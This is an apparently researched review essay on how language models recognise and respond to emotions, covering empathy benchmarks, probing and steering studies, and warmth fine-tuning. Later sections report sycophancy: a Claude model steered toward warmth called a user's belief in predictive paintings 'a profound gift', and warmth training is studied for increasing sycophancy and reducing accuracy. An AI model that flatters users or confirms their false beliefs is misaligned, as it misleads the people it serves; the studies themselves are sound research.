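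The participants were also unusual because they came from the annotation team at Pareto, which supplies human-labelled data, and were used to this sort of work. Some told the researchers informally that they had described past events as if they were happening now, so some of the emotions they tagged may have been remembered. Pareto also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that models need to be tested against human labels. But it has published the conversations and the scoring code, so other researchers can check the results.

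### Ratings from people at work

*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from ten times as many users. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company held 695 conversations with chatbots about things they needed help with. About 44% of the conversations involved information tasks such as writing, and the rest concerned personal or work problems. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, all now very old.

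After each conversation, users rated every reply from "very poor" to "very good" on seven aspects of empathy, including whether it showed an understanding of their feelings, goals and circumstances. They could also mark empathy as irrelevant, and did so for more than half of the replies. These ratings measure perceived empathy and, unlike AttuneBench's tags, don't record which emotion the user felt. But users often explained their ratings, and their explanations show where a model failed to understand them.

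One user was worried about making progress on several projects at once. The chatbot sent seven suggestions, and the user replied that this was rather overwhelming. The chatbot apologised and sent three more. The user called the empathy "superficial" and said that a person who answered like this would have made them feel invalidated. The chatbot had identified the complaint well enough to repeat the word "overwhelming" in its apology, but it hadn't identified what the user wanted instead.

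Conversations with at least one poorly rated reply scored 0.66 points lower for overall empathy on the five-point scale, after adjusting for the topic, the chatbot and the user's characteristics. Suh and colleagues take this to mean that a single failure can spoil the user's impression of the whole conversation. They may be right, but the same person gave both ratings, and a conversation that is already going badly will also tend to contain a bad reply. Researchers would have to insert a poor reply into some conversations at random to test whether the reply itself lowers the overall score.

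Suh and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to read 672 of the conversations and predict how empathetic the user had found the chatbot. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.37 with the users' ratings, so they were somewhat informative. But it named the correct level only 48.7% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing "very good", the most common level. 96% of its predictions were within one level of the user's rating, and the researchers therefore describe its errors as small, but always guessing "good" would have achieved 97% because so few users gave low ratings.

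*From Measurement to Expertise* (2025) also recorded how much empathy users wanted before a task and how much they perceived. It found that different models captured almost the same general notion of empathy, but not the details of its aspects. Users may not distinguish the aspects much either. In the Microsoft-led SENSE-7 study, users' ratings of all seven aspects were so consistent with each other that they behaved like a single scale.

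Neither AttuneBench nor SENSE-7 suggests that a transcript contains everything a model needs to know. One SENSE-7 user marked replies down for lacking videos, which the user had never asked for. The same user typed "simple steps to adopt", meaning a kind but firm leadership style, and got advice about adopting a child. The user complained that the chatbot should have asked what they meant. In AttuneBench, a model can ask such a question in its draft reply, but the participant isn't there to answer, so the model must keep predicting from the old transcript.

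## Does reading emotions well go with responding well?

Comparing how well models read emotions with how well they reply to upset people is a rough test of whether their caring replies come from understanding. If they do, the models that read emotions best should also write the best replies, whereas a model whose replies come only from practice in producing caring language could be good at one skill without being good at the other. The test is rough because a model could understand someone and still reply badly for other reasons.

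### Testing both skills in the same models

Lv and colleagues made this comparison with FACET, a 480-item test with Chinese and English versions. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the items, and psychologists and psychotherapists rewrote and filtered them.

Three hundred of the items have correct answers and mostly test how well a model reads emotions. In three of the five tasks, the model chooses from a list of 62 emotions to name a feeling that a narrator describes openly, that a speaker is hiding, or that someone is likely to have after an event. In the other two, it identifies the best response to a social dilemma and the level of suicide risk in a case description.

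The remaining items test how well a model responds. The model writes one reply to an upset person, and a judge compares it with another model's reply on one of five qualities: whether it matches the person's tone, conveys understanding, encourages the person to say more, offers useful help or sounds natural. These comparisons produce Elo ratings. All nine models are from 2025.

| Model | Chinese test score | Chinese reply rating | English test score | English reply rating |
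|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3% | 1088 | 57.4% | 1041 |
| GPT-5 | 63.0% | 825 | 53.8% | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.6% | 994 | 53.4% | 1079 |
| Grok 4 | 57.5% | 975 | 47.1% | 1089 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.9% | 1054 | 44.0% | 1164 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 54.2% | 1252 | 49.7% | 1080 |
| Kimi-k2 | 51.8% | 1214 | 46.9% | 1263 |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.1% | 996 | 39.8% | 891 |
| GLM-4.5 | 46.7% | 997 | 43.7% | 1150 |

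GPT-5 had the second-highest score on the Chinese test (63.02%), but its Chinese replies were rated the lowest of all. Kimi-k2 came seventh on the Chinese test (51.78%), but its replies were rated second-highest. In direct comparisons of the two models' replies, GPT-5 won 11.5% of the time in Chinese and 1.4% in English, not counting draws.

Across the nine models, test scores and reply ratings correlate at about −0.25 in Chinese and −0.08 in English. Without GPT-5, the Chinese correlation is 0.07, so that one model accounts for the impression that models that read emotions better write worse replies. Nine models are also too few to rule out a moderate link in either direction.

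Lv and colleagues sort most of the models into three profiles. They calculate how many standard deviations each model's test score and reply rating are from the average, then subtract the test figure from the reply figure to get a gap. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude have negative gaps and count as "cognitive-dominant" (GPT-5's gap in Chinese is −3.11). Kimi-k2 and GLM-4.5 have positive gaps and count as "interactive-dominant". Doubao, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 are "context-dependent" because their gaps change with the language. Doubao's is 1.90 in Chinese and −0.22 in English.

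These labels can mislead because they describe the difference between two scores, not how high either score is. Gemini's Chinese replies ranked third, so it did well at both skills. GLM-4.5's Chinese replies were below average, and its gap there is positive only because its test score was the lowest. Even if the two skills were unrelated, some models would have large gaps by chance.

### Emotions that people hide

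Every model was worse at naming hidden emotions than open ones. Average accuracy dropped from 60% for open emotions to 47% for hidden ones in Chinese, and from 51% to 29% in English. The best score on hidden emotions in English was Gemini's 38.33%. Random guessing among 62 emotions would be right less than 2% of the time, so the models still did much better than chance.

In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature". He dwells on seniority and offers no specific suggestions. Test-takers must identify what the junior colleague is feeling when he replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?"

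His question politely makes it obvious that the criticism he just heard had no substance, though taken literally it is a request for advice. The answer key lists aversion or dissatisfaction, but most models chose "grievance". Lv and colleagues say models often made this mistake, reading restrained resistance as passive hurt.

Appraisal theory helps to explain the difference. In both readings, the junior colleague blames the senior one, but the readings differ in how much he thinks he can do about it. He is more likely to be hurt if he feels powerless, but if he answers back, he probably thinks he can still win the argument. A chatbot that assumed he was hurt might tell him his feelings are valid when he would rather have help preparing for the next meeting.

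Lv and colleagues suggest that the cause is in the training text. People often write openly about feeling wronged, but they tend to express resistance to a superior indirectly, and the signs are easy to miss when a conversation appears without its social setting.

Newer models are much better at this kind of reading. In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a test from *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese drama full of polite insults. In one scene, a consort congratulates a pregnant rival on conceiving within days. Everyone present knows that the Emperor has barely visited the rival, so the consort is really asking whose child it is. GPT-5 scored 52.3% on the test and GPT-6 Astra scored 73.5%. On the hardest task, describing in free text how each listener would react, GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 58.4%.

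These results aren't comparable with FACET's, because the multiple-choice questions have only three or four options. Some models may also have relied on training data about the series. When Kang and colleagues renamed the characters, Qwen3.8-Max's accuracy dropped from 67.9% to 58.2%.

### Crisis recognition

FACET's suicide-risk task uses a five-level scale, from passive thoughts of suicide to an attempt or preparations for one, so random guessing would score 20%. Scores in Chinese ranged from 33.9% for GLM-4.5 to 77.2% for Gemini, with GPT-5 at 72.8%. Gemini also led in English, with 72.2%.

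The models had the most trouble with the middle three levels, and most of them overrated the danger when the signs conflicted. For example, when one user was frustrated with work but looking forward to a holiday, several models gave an elevated rating because of isolated negative phrases.

Missing a real crisis is far worse than raising a false alarm, so some caution is sensible. But the user with the holiday has been misread, and a reply full of crisis advice may put them off talking at all. FACET counts any wrong level as an error, whether the model was one level too high or four too low, so its accuracy figures don't show which models would miss someone in serious danger.

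### Why a good reader might get a low rating

Lv and colleagues hypothesize, but have not tested, that training rewards empathetic wording over reasoning about feelings. This might explain why Kimi-k2 was better at replying than at reading emotions. It fits GPT-5 less well, because GPT-5 read emotions well and then lost partly because its replies turned into lists of solutions.

GPT-5's low ratings may instead reflect the judge's bias against its style. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the nine models tested, judged all the replies, and no users or human raters compared them. The models' names were hidden, and the judging doesn't seem to have been biased much towards Gemini's own replies, since it ranked its English ones last for useful help.

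Its instructions, however, put models that write long, structured answers at a disadvantage. They penalised English replies of more than 300 words and, for naturalness, advised against giving more than three suggestions or using phrases such as "first, second". In English, GPT-5 came last for naturalness and for matching the person's tone, but second for useful help. Presumably it understood people about equally well in all three cases.

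Style can also raise ratings. According to *HEART*, raters sometimes found models more empathic than people partly because the models were polite, fluent and balanced in tone. A style that raters dislike can presumably lower a model's rating, even when the model has understood the person.

FACET's ratings can still be meaningful. A list of communication frameworks may be a poor reply to someone who is crying, however well the model has understood her. Lv and colleagues also compared several models' judgements with those of three psychology experts before choosing a judge, and Gemini agreed with the experts reasonably well (kappa = 0.64).

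GPT-5 agreed with them slightly more closely (0.67) and was ahead of Gemini on four of the five qualities. Lv and colleagues still chose Gemini because it was more consistent across the five and better at judging naturalness. So GPT-5 could identify the replies experts preferred but seldom wrote replies that won. However, a judge has the criteria in its prompt, and GPT-5 may not take them into account when it is just answering someone.

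Other research has found that some models have relevant knowledge but fail to use it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three fairly small models on questions about what characters know and what they will do next. An item might describe a shopper picking up a sealed carton of sour milk, then ask whether she knows the milk is sour and whether she will pay for it. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the questions about mental states correctly but only 28.9% of those about behaviour, where guessing would get 50%. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised its score on the behaviour questions to 63.2%.

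GPT-5 might similarly detect that someone feels neglected but not use this when it writes. But the gap was much smaller on Saxena and colleagues' other tests, and one model showed the reverse on one of them. Bollepally and colleagues could detect the user's emotion inside a small Llama model, but it was weaker in the model's reply, especially for anger, though a good reply to an angry person needn't sound angry.

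### Doubtful answer keys and translations

The test scores may also be less accurate than they look. In one of FACET's social dilemmas, a best man has seen the groom behave promiscuously at the bachelor party. The bride suspects something and asks whether he has noticed anything unusual. The correct answer, according to the key, is to advise her to postpone the wedding if she has serious doubts. A model that suggests asking the groom directly gets no credit, although many people would consider that answer at least as good.

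Experts often disagree about unspoken emotions. In *Surfacing the Unsaid*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to label 300 difficult Chinese passages, on which two models had already disagreed, using a list of 25 emotions. The experts reached majority agreement on only 44% of the passages, and their average kappa was 0.34. Kappa rose to 0.67 on passages where they agreed about whether the wording and the underlying feeling were positive, neutral or negative, so much of their disagreement was about whether the speaker felt good or bad rather than fine distinctions such as annoyance versus irritability. FACET's items went through expert review, so its answer keys are probably more reliable than these labels, but with 62 emotions to choose from, some disputed answers seem inevitable.

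Lv and colleagues used back-translation to check that the English items matched the originals, translating the text back into its original language and comparing the results. This can reveal a mistranslated sentence, but not whether an English speaker would hide irritation behind the same polite question.

The scores suggest that something went wrong with the list of 62 in English. From Chinese to English, average accuracy fell by 18 points on hidden emotions, 9 on open ones and 5 on predicting emotions. All three tasks use that list. Accuracy fell by only 2 points on crisis recognition and stayed at 64% on the social dilemmas. If models were worse at understanding situations in English, their accuracy on the dilemmas should have fallen too.

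The problem may be the list, because Lv and colleagues chose its emotions partly for their relevance to Chinese. "Grievance", for instance, is probably a translation of *weiqu*, the feeling of being wronged and having to put up with it. An English speaker with a grievance may well be fighting back, so "grievance" is a defensible answer to the question about the junior colleague.

Lv and colleagues emphasise culture more than translation. They argue that GPT-5 has extensive knowledge of Chinese emotions but that its Chinese replies still follow English habits. Doubao, from a Chinese company, wrote the best-rated Chinese replies but ranked only fifth in English, which fits their view. Kimi-k2, which is also Chinese, fits it less well because it ranked first in English.

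Errors in the answer keys also add noise to the test scores, which makes related skills look less related than they are. The correlations between reading and replying were near zero, but FACET may be too imprecise to detect a real link.

Scores on one of the five tasks, the social dilemmas, correlate with reply ratings, at 0.87 in English and 0.46 in Chinese. In English, Kimi-k2 did best on both, and GPT-5 and Qwen3 did worst on both. With five tasks in two languages, one strong correlation could be partly luck. Still, choosing what to say to someone is plausibly closer to writing a good reply than choosing the right word for their feeling is.

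### Understanding and generation as separate skills

In their own comparison, Lubrano and colleagues likewise found that a model's rank on recognising emotions, predicting preferences or writing good replies was largely independent of its rank on the other two. *Disentangling Emotion Understanding and Generation in Large Language Models* (Jafari, Lefever and Hoste, 2026) tested five models on understanding and generation separately, and its results only partly agree with FACET's.

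The study used transcripts from short clips of YouTube monologues, such as book and film reviews, each labelled with one of seven emotions. To test understanding, the researchers asked each model to name the emotion. To test generation, they had the model strip the emotion out of a transcript and then put it back in, and five people judged which emotion the new text expressed. Generation scores correlated with understanding scores at about 0.70, while the study's two measures of understanding correlated with each other at 0.96.

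Jafari and colleagues conclude that understanding scores are a poor proxy for generation. But 0.70 is a fairly strong positive correlation, and GPT-4.1 was the best model at both. With only five models, the difference between 0.70 and 0.96 could easily be chance. The correlation also depends on the scoring method. The main analysis gives partial credit when a model confuses similar emotions, while using the study's ordinary F1 scores gives a correlation of about 0.85.

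The generation task in this study also differs from responding to someone. The instructions named the emotion to express, so the model didn't have to work out what anybody felt, and there was nobody to comfort. A model could do this task perfectly and still send a bland reply to the writer of the birthday message.

Training a model in one skill and measuring the other would be better evidence than comparing finished models, which differ in many ways. Kang and colleagues trained a small model on expert interpretations of the court drama. Its accuracy at picking the right interpretation in multiple-choice questions rose from 36.8% to 67.0%, but its score for describing listeners' reactions in free text stayed at about 27%.

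*EmoLLM* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from training a model to reason through a person's appraisals before answering. The trained model's replies scored higher for empathy and guidance than the original model's, as one would expect if understanding emotions helps a model respond well. But an automated judge gave those scores, so the training may partly have taught the model a style that such judges rate highly.

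## What do a model's internal states show about its grasp of emotion?

When a model writes a poor reply to someone who is upset, the reply alone doesn't show whether the model misread the person's feelings or identified them correctly but didn't use that information. Researchers can look for the difference inside the model because they can record every number it computes while producing the reply, but it is hard to work out what those numbers mean.

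### Probes, patching and steering

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then adjusts the list, one layer at a time. These lists are the model's activations. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, has 16 layers and uses 2,048 numbers per token. In each layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second component processes the result. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's numbers to choose the next token.

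A list of 2,048 numbers describes a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. A "direction" in that space is a particular combination of changes to the numbers. Researchers often find that moving along one direction corresponds to more or less of some concept, such as anger.

To build a probe for anger, researchers run many angry and non-angry texts through the model and record the activations **x** at one layer. They then fit weights **w** and a constant b so that the score **w**·**x** + b is high for the angry texts and low for the others. If the probe also works on new texts, the activations at that layer carry information about anger in an easily readable form.

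The model may still not use that information. A probe might also recover the number of commas in a message from the activations, but removing one comma would barely change the reply. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the reply changes.

Activation patching uses two texts to test whether a model's activations affect its answer. Suppose a model labels "My dog died last week" as sadness and "I saw mouldy food" as disgust. A researcher saves the activations from the first text at, say, layer 10, then runs the second text and replaces its layer-10 activations with the saved ones. If the model now labels the second text as sadness, the saved activations contained the information that determined the label. In a related method, called a knockout, the researcher replaces the activations with zeros or random numbers to see what the model can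 no longer do.

To steer a model, a researcher chooses a direction **v** and a strength β, replaces the activation **x** at a chosen layer with **x** + β**v**/‖**v**‖, and lets the model continue. The direction can come from a probe that separates two emotions. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that adding this direction tests whether it has a causal effect, which probing alone does not. But a large β can produce activations that would never occur in normal use, so steering may show effects that the direction can have but usually doesn't.

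### From a story to an emotion word

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) used all of these methods on ten fairly small models. Their texts came from a collection of 6,800 short descriptions by people recalling an event that had made them feel a particular emotion. The writers also rated how they had judged the event, including how pleasant it was and who was responsible. The correct answers therefore came from the people who had felt the emotion, which is rare in this field.

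The models had to complete a prompt with one of 13 labels (12 emotions and "neutral"). They agreed with the writer about 40% of the time or a little more, compared with about 50% for other people. The researchers then analysed only the descriptions that a model had labelled correctly. That makes sense for studying how models reach right answers, but it leaves out the misreadings, which would be especially useful to understand in a chatbot.

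In every model, the emotion became readable around the middle layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probe's accuracy rose until about layer 10 and then levelled off. The patching results were consistent with this. Overwriting the last token's full activations had no effect in the early layers, but from about layer 10 it usually transferred the emotion from one text to the other. That is unsurprising in the last few layers, where the activations are about to become the answer. Patching attention alone was more informative because it worked only around layers 9 to 11. Knocking out attention after that point barely changed the answers.

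So the model seems to combine the story's emotional content and form a label in a few middle layers. As a check, Tak and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B prompts in the same format but asked for the first word of each text instead of the emotion. The final layers mattered most for that task, so the middle layers aren't simply where the model answers any question.

The researchers also tested whether the label depends on the judgements from appraisal theory. They trained probes to predict the writers' ratings, removed the overlap between judgements, and steered Llama 3.2 1B with the resulting directions at layer 9. Increasing other people's responsibility for the event produced more "anger" labels, and decreasing it produced more "guilt". Increasing pleasantness produced more "joy" and "pride". When they both increased pleasantness and decreased other people's responsibility, "pride" went up and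 "joy" disappeared, as one would expect if people are proud of what they did themselves.

The paper introduces this idea with a person's own responsibility, which should turn sadness into guilt, but it gives its most detailed results for other people's responsibility. In the birthday case, the equivalent would be to increase the sister's share of the blame without changing the message, and to find that the model's label moves towards anger.

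This is good evidence that the label depends on something like who did what, because the text itself never changed. But the steering works only in a narrow range of layers. It gave psychologically odd results in earlier layers and had little effect in later ones. Tak and colleagues also point out that the judgements may merely be correlated with the emotions inside the model. If the direction for "someone else is responsible" overlaps with the direction for anger, adding the first may do little more than add anger.

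### Emotion vectors in Claude

Anthropic studied a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and looked at whole conversations as well as labels. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, for a total of 205,200. Claude was told not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey a character's guilt, for example, through what she did, said and noticed.

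The researchers then fed the stories back into Claude and recorded its activations at a layer about two-thirds of the way through. They averaged the activations for each emotion, starting from the 50th token of each story, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average over all 171 emotions from each emotion's average. To filter out variation unrelated to emotion, they also removed the main directions in which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues. This gave each emotion an "emotion vector", a direction that distinguishes stories about that emotion from stories about the others.

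The vectors also responded to users' messages that didn't name an emotion. One test message, chosen to suggest guilt, was from a user who had forgotten their mother's birthday and whose mother had found out that they were at a party. Messages about good news raised activation of the "happy" and "proud" vectors, and messages about loss or threat raised activation of "sad" and "afraid".

Vectors for similar emotions also lie close together, and the main axis of the 171 vectors runs from unpleasant to pleasant. Positions along that axis have a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of the same emotions.

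This resemblance is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on Google's Gemma 2 27B with a new set of stories from Claude and found a correlation of 0.72. But the correlation was already 0.48 before the first layer had run, when each token's numbers reflect only that token and not its context. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" were almost identical at that stage. A second axis, from calm to agitated, depended more on the layers. Its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.18 to 0.67, though that result held only in the later layers and with the full list of emotions. Anthropic likewise expected that much simpler language software might produce a similar map, and treats the map as a sanity check.

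The replication is more useful for showing where the map comes from. Hollowell used a version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, so the map must come from learning to predict text rather than from training the model to act as a caring assistant.

Hollowell also ran the vectors over 47,274 ordinary documents to find where each one responds most strongly. For just over half of the vectors, the strongest response was on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". The vectors did pick out emotional passages as a whole, so averaging over a passage is much safer than trusting one high reading. They also don't seem to be keyword detectors. The emotion word itself appeared in 148 of the top documents, but the strongest response was on that word in only nine of them.

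### Meaning and wording

A model that only matched words would miss a change in meaning that involved no emotional vocabulary. The Tylenol test showed that Claude can detect such a change. When Anthropic altered only the number in "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", the activations of the "afraid" and "calm" vectors changed.

A second version shows where in the model this happens. The user feels "really great", has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, and wants help getting more. The early layers responded similarly to the two doses, but in the later layers the "terrified" vector was clearly more active for 8,000 mg. By then, the model had combined the number with the drug, and the danger depends on both.

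Anthropic interprets the "terrified" response as the model's assessment of the situation, not of the cheerful speaker's mood. The test therefore separates meaning from wording, but the meaning it detects concerns the dose rather than the speaker's feelings.

Other tests examine more directly whether the model tracks what a particular person feels. In one, a user says their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words. In the later layers, the difference between the two versions persisted through the identical sentence, and just before the reply the "happy" vector was much more active in the "really good" version. In another test, the early layers responded similarly whether or not the user was feeling a given emotion, while the later layers distinguished the two cases. When a text described two people with different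 emotions and then referred back to one of them, the representation of that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, even if the reference was only "her".

Bollepally and colleagues measured how much better probes identify emotion than a classifier that uses only word counts. They gave Llama 3.2 3B 4,000 short descriptions of situations, divided equally among ten emotions, and trained probes at every layer. The best probe, at layer 11, identified the emotion in 63.6% of the descriptions it hadn't seen, compared with 10% for guessing. The word-count classifier, which gave extra weight to distinctive words, got 54.6%. A probe on the activations before the first layer did no better, at 54.5%.

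Most of the probe's success could therefore come from vocabulary, and the model's processing adds about nine points. The probe distinguished "devastated" from "sad" with 75.5% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for word counts. But it did slightly worse than word counts on "afraid" and "terrified", which are so close in meaning that someone describing an encounter with a mountain lion could reasonably choose either.

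Nine points is a modest gain for a small model, but word matching can't explain it. Word matching also can't explain why Claude responds differently to two messages that differ only in a dose, or to the same party described by two different couples. At least these models, then, must use more than word matching. A model could still rely on emotion words for most everyday messages, which tend to contain plenty of them.

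### Whose emotion, and for how long

In a conversation, a model has to keep at least two speakers' emotions apart. Anthropic examined this with dialogues between a human and an AI assistant in which each had a randomly chosen emotion, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. The researchers derived one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other party's.

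The two sets of vectors were nearly at right angles, so a high reading for "angry" in one is almost no help in predicting the reading in the other. Claude can therefore represent a furious user and a calm assistant at the same time. The same vectors turned up when the researchers replaced the user and Claude with "Person 1" and "Person 2", so the model seems to use them to follow characters in dialogue generally. The vectors for the other party also seemed to include something about how the current speaker might react to that party.

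The researchers also wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone, such as one from a user who had put their whole retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. They measured the original emotion vectors at the end of each message and again at the last token before Claude's reply. The two sets of readings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.11). The readings just before the reply predicted its emotional tone better (correlation 0.87) than the readings at the end of the message did (0.59).

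In all eight cases, the "loving" vector became much more active just before the reply. Anthropic takes this to mean that Claude prepares a caring response whatever the user expresses. If so, some of the warmth in its replies is a default and isn't evidence that it understood the user. The other vectors varied from message to message, so anything that tailors a reply to a particular user would have to come from them or from something the vectors don't capture.

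The vectors also represent whichever emotion is most relevant to the words at hand, not how someone feels over time. If a user mentions that her father has died and then asks for a pasta recipe, the "sad" vector may well fade while the model writes the recipe.

Anthropic looked for a more lasting record by training a probe on dialogues in which characters expressed their emotions, hid them or talked about something else. The probe identified hidden emotions 76% of the time when choosing among 15 options. But when the researchers ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the strongest responses had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues, which shows why a probe's accuracy isn't enough to establish that it detects emotion.

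The model can still use what the user said about the father, because attention can retrieve information from any earlier point in the conversation that the model still has access to. If the user adds that the recipe was his, the representation of grief can become active again. The model may retrieve the sadness whenever it is relevant, rather than sustaining it between reminders as a person in mourning does. It is unclear from these experiments how reliably this happens over a long conversation, since most of them used only a message or two.

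Anthropic also found a pattern for "deflected" emotion, in which a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry. A model would need something like this to read "It's fine" correctly in the birthday message.

### Steering Claude towards warmth

Anthropic used steering to test whether the emotion vectors affect sycophancy. In these tests, Claude responded to users who held unlikely beliefs or pressed it to change its position. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic. Subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher.

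One user believed their paintings predicted the future and had become scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude explained how coincidences can look like predictions, suggested sealing a dated painting with a witness, and added that the fear was real and worth talking to someone about. With the "loving" vector added, it called the paintings "a profound gift" and advised the user to paint hopeful scenes instead. With the vector subtracted, it rejected the belief more bluntly than usual.

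Both replies answered the same message, in which the user plainly stated what they felt. The steered reply was warmer, but it confirmed the belief that was causing the user's fear, and the ordinary reply dealt with that fear better. So making the model warmer can make its reply fit the person less well. The experiment doesn't show whether the steered model no longer represented the user's fear or still represented it and answered differently.

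"Happy" and "calm" had the same effect, so affection isn't the only possible cause. Anthropic suggests that developers aim for honest disagreement delivered warmly, or find ways to separate warmth from sycophancy altogether.

### From the message to the reply

Bollepally and colleagues compared the emotion in a user's message with the emotion in the model's reply. For each of the ten emotions, they took the average activations at layer 11 and subtracted the overall average, much as Anthropic did, to get a direction **d**. They then gave the model 20 opening messages for each emotion and told it to answer in one or two sentences as a medical assistant. To score how closely a text's activations **h** align with an emotion, they used the cosine of the angle between **h** and **d**, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The drift is the message's alignment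 minus the reply's:

drift = cos(**h**_message, **d**) − cos(**h**_reply, **d**)

A positive drift means that the reply is less aligned with the user's emotion than the message was.

| Emotion | Average drift |
|---|---|
| Furious | 0.269 |
| Angry | 0.229 |
| Devastated | 0.166 |
| Afraid | 0.140 |
| Terrified | 0.135 |
| Anxious | 0.086 |
| Sad | 0.085 |
| Lonely | 0.077 |
| Hopeful | 0.017 |
| Grateful | −0.070 |

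Overall, average alignment fell from 0.239 in the messages to 0.125 in the replies, and drift was positive in 77% of cases. A good reply to a furious person shouldn't itself be furious, so these figures don't show that the model serves grateful users well and furious ones badly. Someone who has just found a dent in their car door might be glad to read "That's infuriating. Did anyone see it happen?", which acknowledges the anger in two words and then starts to help. Gratitude and hope are easier to share, so a good reply to a hopeful person will often sound hopeful too.

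Bollepally and colleagues accept that the calmer replies may be appropriate. They also suggest that training may have biased the model toward positive or neutral language, and that the medical role could have strengthened this bias. Nobody rated the replies, so we can't tell from the study which were soothing and which were evasive.

The method also limits what drift can show about the model's grasp of the user. The researchers calculated each reply's alignment from its text alone, without the message it was answering, so the figure measures how the reply reads rather than what the model represented while writing it. If Llama resembles Claude, it represents the user's anger during its own turn along a separate direction, which this calculation doesn't examine.

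Some of the messages also gave the model little evidence of the writer's emotion. One message labeled "furious" was "I spent 5 hours baking a cake yesterday." The labels describe the whole situation the writer had in mind, but this message stops before anything has gone wrong, so no reader could be expected to find fury in it.

### Whether the right representation shapes the reply

Tak's steering changed a one-word label, not a whole reply. In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) tried to change how empathetic whole replies were in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The study separated two aspects of expressed empathy: showing an understanding of the other person's experience, and reacting to it with feeling. Probes could detect both in all three models.

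Steering was much less successful. Adding the direction for emotional reaction raised an automated empathy score, but the increase was only about 26% of the natural gap between a model's replies to emotional and neutral messages in Qwen2.5-7B, 8% in Llama 3.1 8B and 4% in Gemma 2 9B. Six volunteers also compared replies, but they did little better than chance even on pairs designed to differ in warmth, so their answers can't be used to tell whether people would notice the change.

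Adding the direction for understanding had no measurable effect, but Jisun doesn't count this as proof that it did nothing. The automated classifier also failed to distinguish equally warm replies that differed in how specifically they showed understanding, so it could have missed a real change. Removing the direction from Gemma lowered the classifier's score for understanding from 0.31 to 0.11 on a scale that runs to 2. The replies also became shorter, though this didn't seem to explain the whole drop. Gemma may therefore use this information when it writes, even though adding more of it didn't make the replies measurably more understanding.

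*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) also found that empathy was easier to detect in a model than to control. Its probes separated empathic from unempathic text almost perfectly, but steering succeeded only 65.3% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B and 61.7% in the smaller Phi-3-mini. Steering made a version of Llama without safety training more empathic in 94.4% of attempts, but the model broke down when the researchers steered it toward less empathy.

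A weak effect from steering doesn't prove that a model doesn't use what it represents. The change may have been too crude or in the wrong place, and Anthropic's steering had obvious effects on Claude. But these studies mostly steered the model towards a general quality, such as lovingness or empathy. To find out whether a caring reply depends on a correct reading of the user, researchers would need to change the model's representation of that user's feelings. With the birthday message, they could replace the representation of "hurt" with "relieved" and leave the text alone. If the model then answered the question about flowers without consoling the writer, its sympathy would have depended on its reading of her, whereas if it still consoled her, the sympathy would have come from something else.

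## What happens to a model's accuracy when it is trained to sound warm?

A developer who wants a permanently warmer chatbot would normally train the model on warm replies rather than steer it. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tests whether this training affects the model's factual accuracy, which it shouldn't if warmth is only a matter of tone.

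### Changing the tone of real conversations

The researchers, from the Oxford Internet Institute, selected 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, containing 3,667 replies. They balanced the selection between factual questions, creative tasks, technical problems, requests for advice, refusals and everything else. GPT-4o then rewrote each reply to sound warmer without changing its content. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the researchers told GPT-4o to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, say "we", offer reassurance, and acknowledge and validate the user's feelings.

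Next, the researchers fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, continuing each model's training until it wrote in a similar style. The models were GPT-4o, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B). To check that the replies had become warmer, they used SocioT Warmth, a score that compares how probable a text is after "My friend said" and after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

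They then gave the original and warm models 500 general knowledge questions, 500 questions that people often answer with a popular falsehood, 500 medical questions and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers against a key. The researchers also repeated the questions with an added sentence about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the chatbot or the stakes. In half of the conditions, the user also stated a false belief about the answer.

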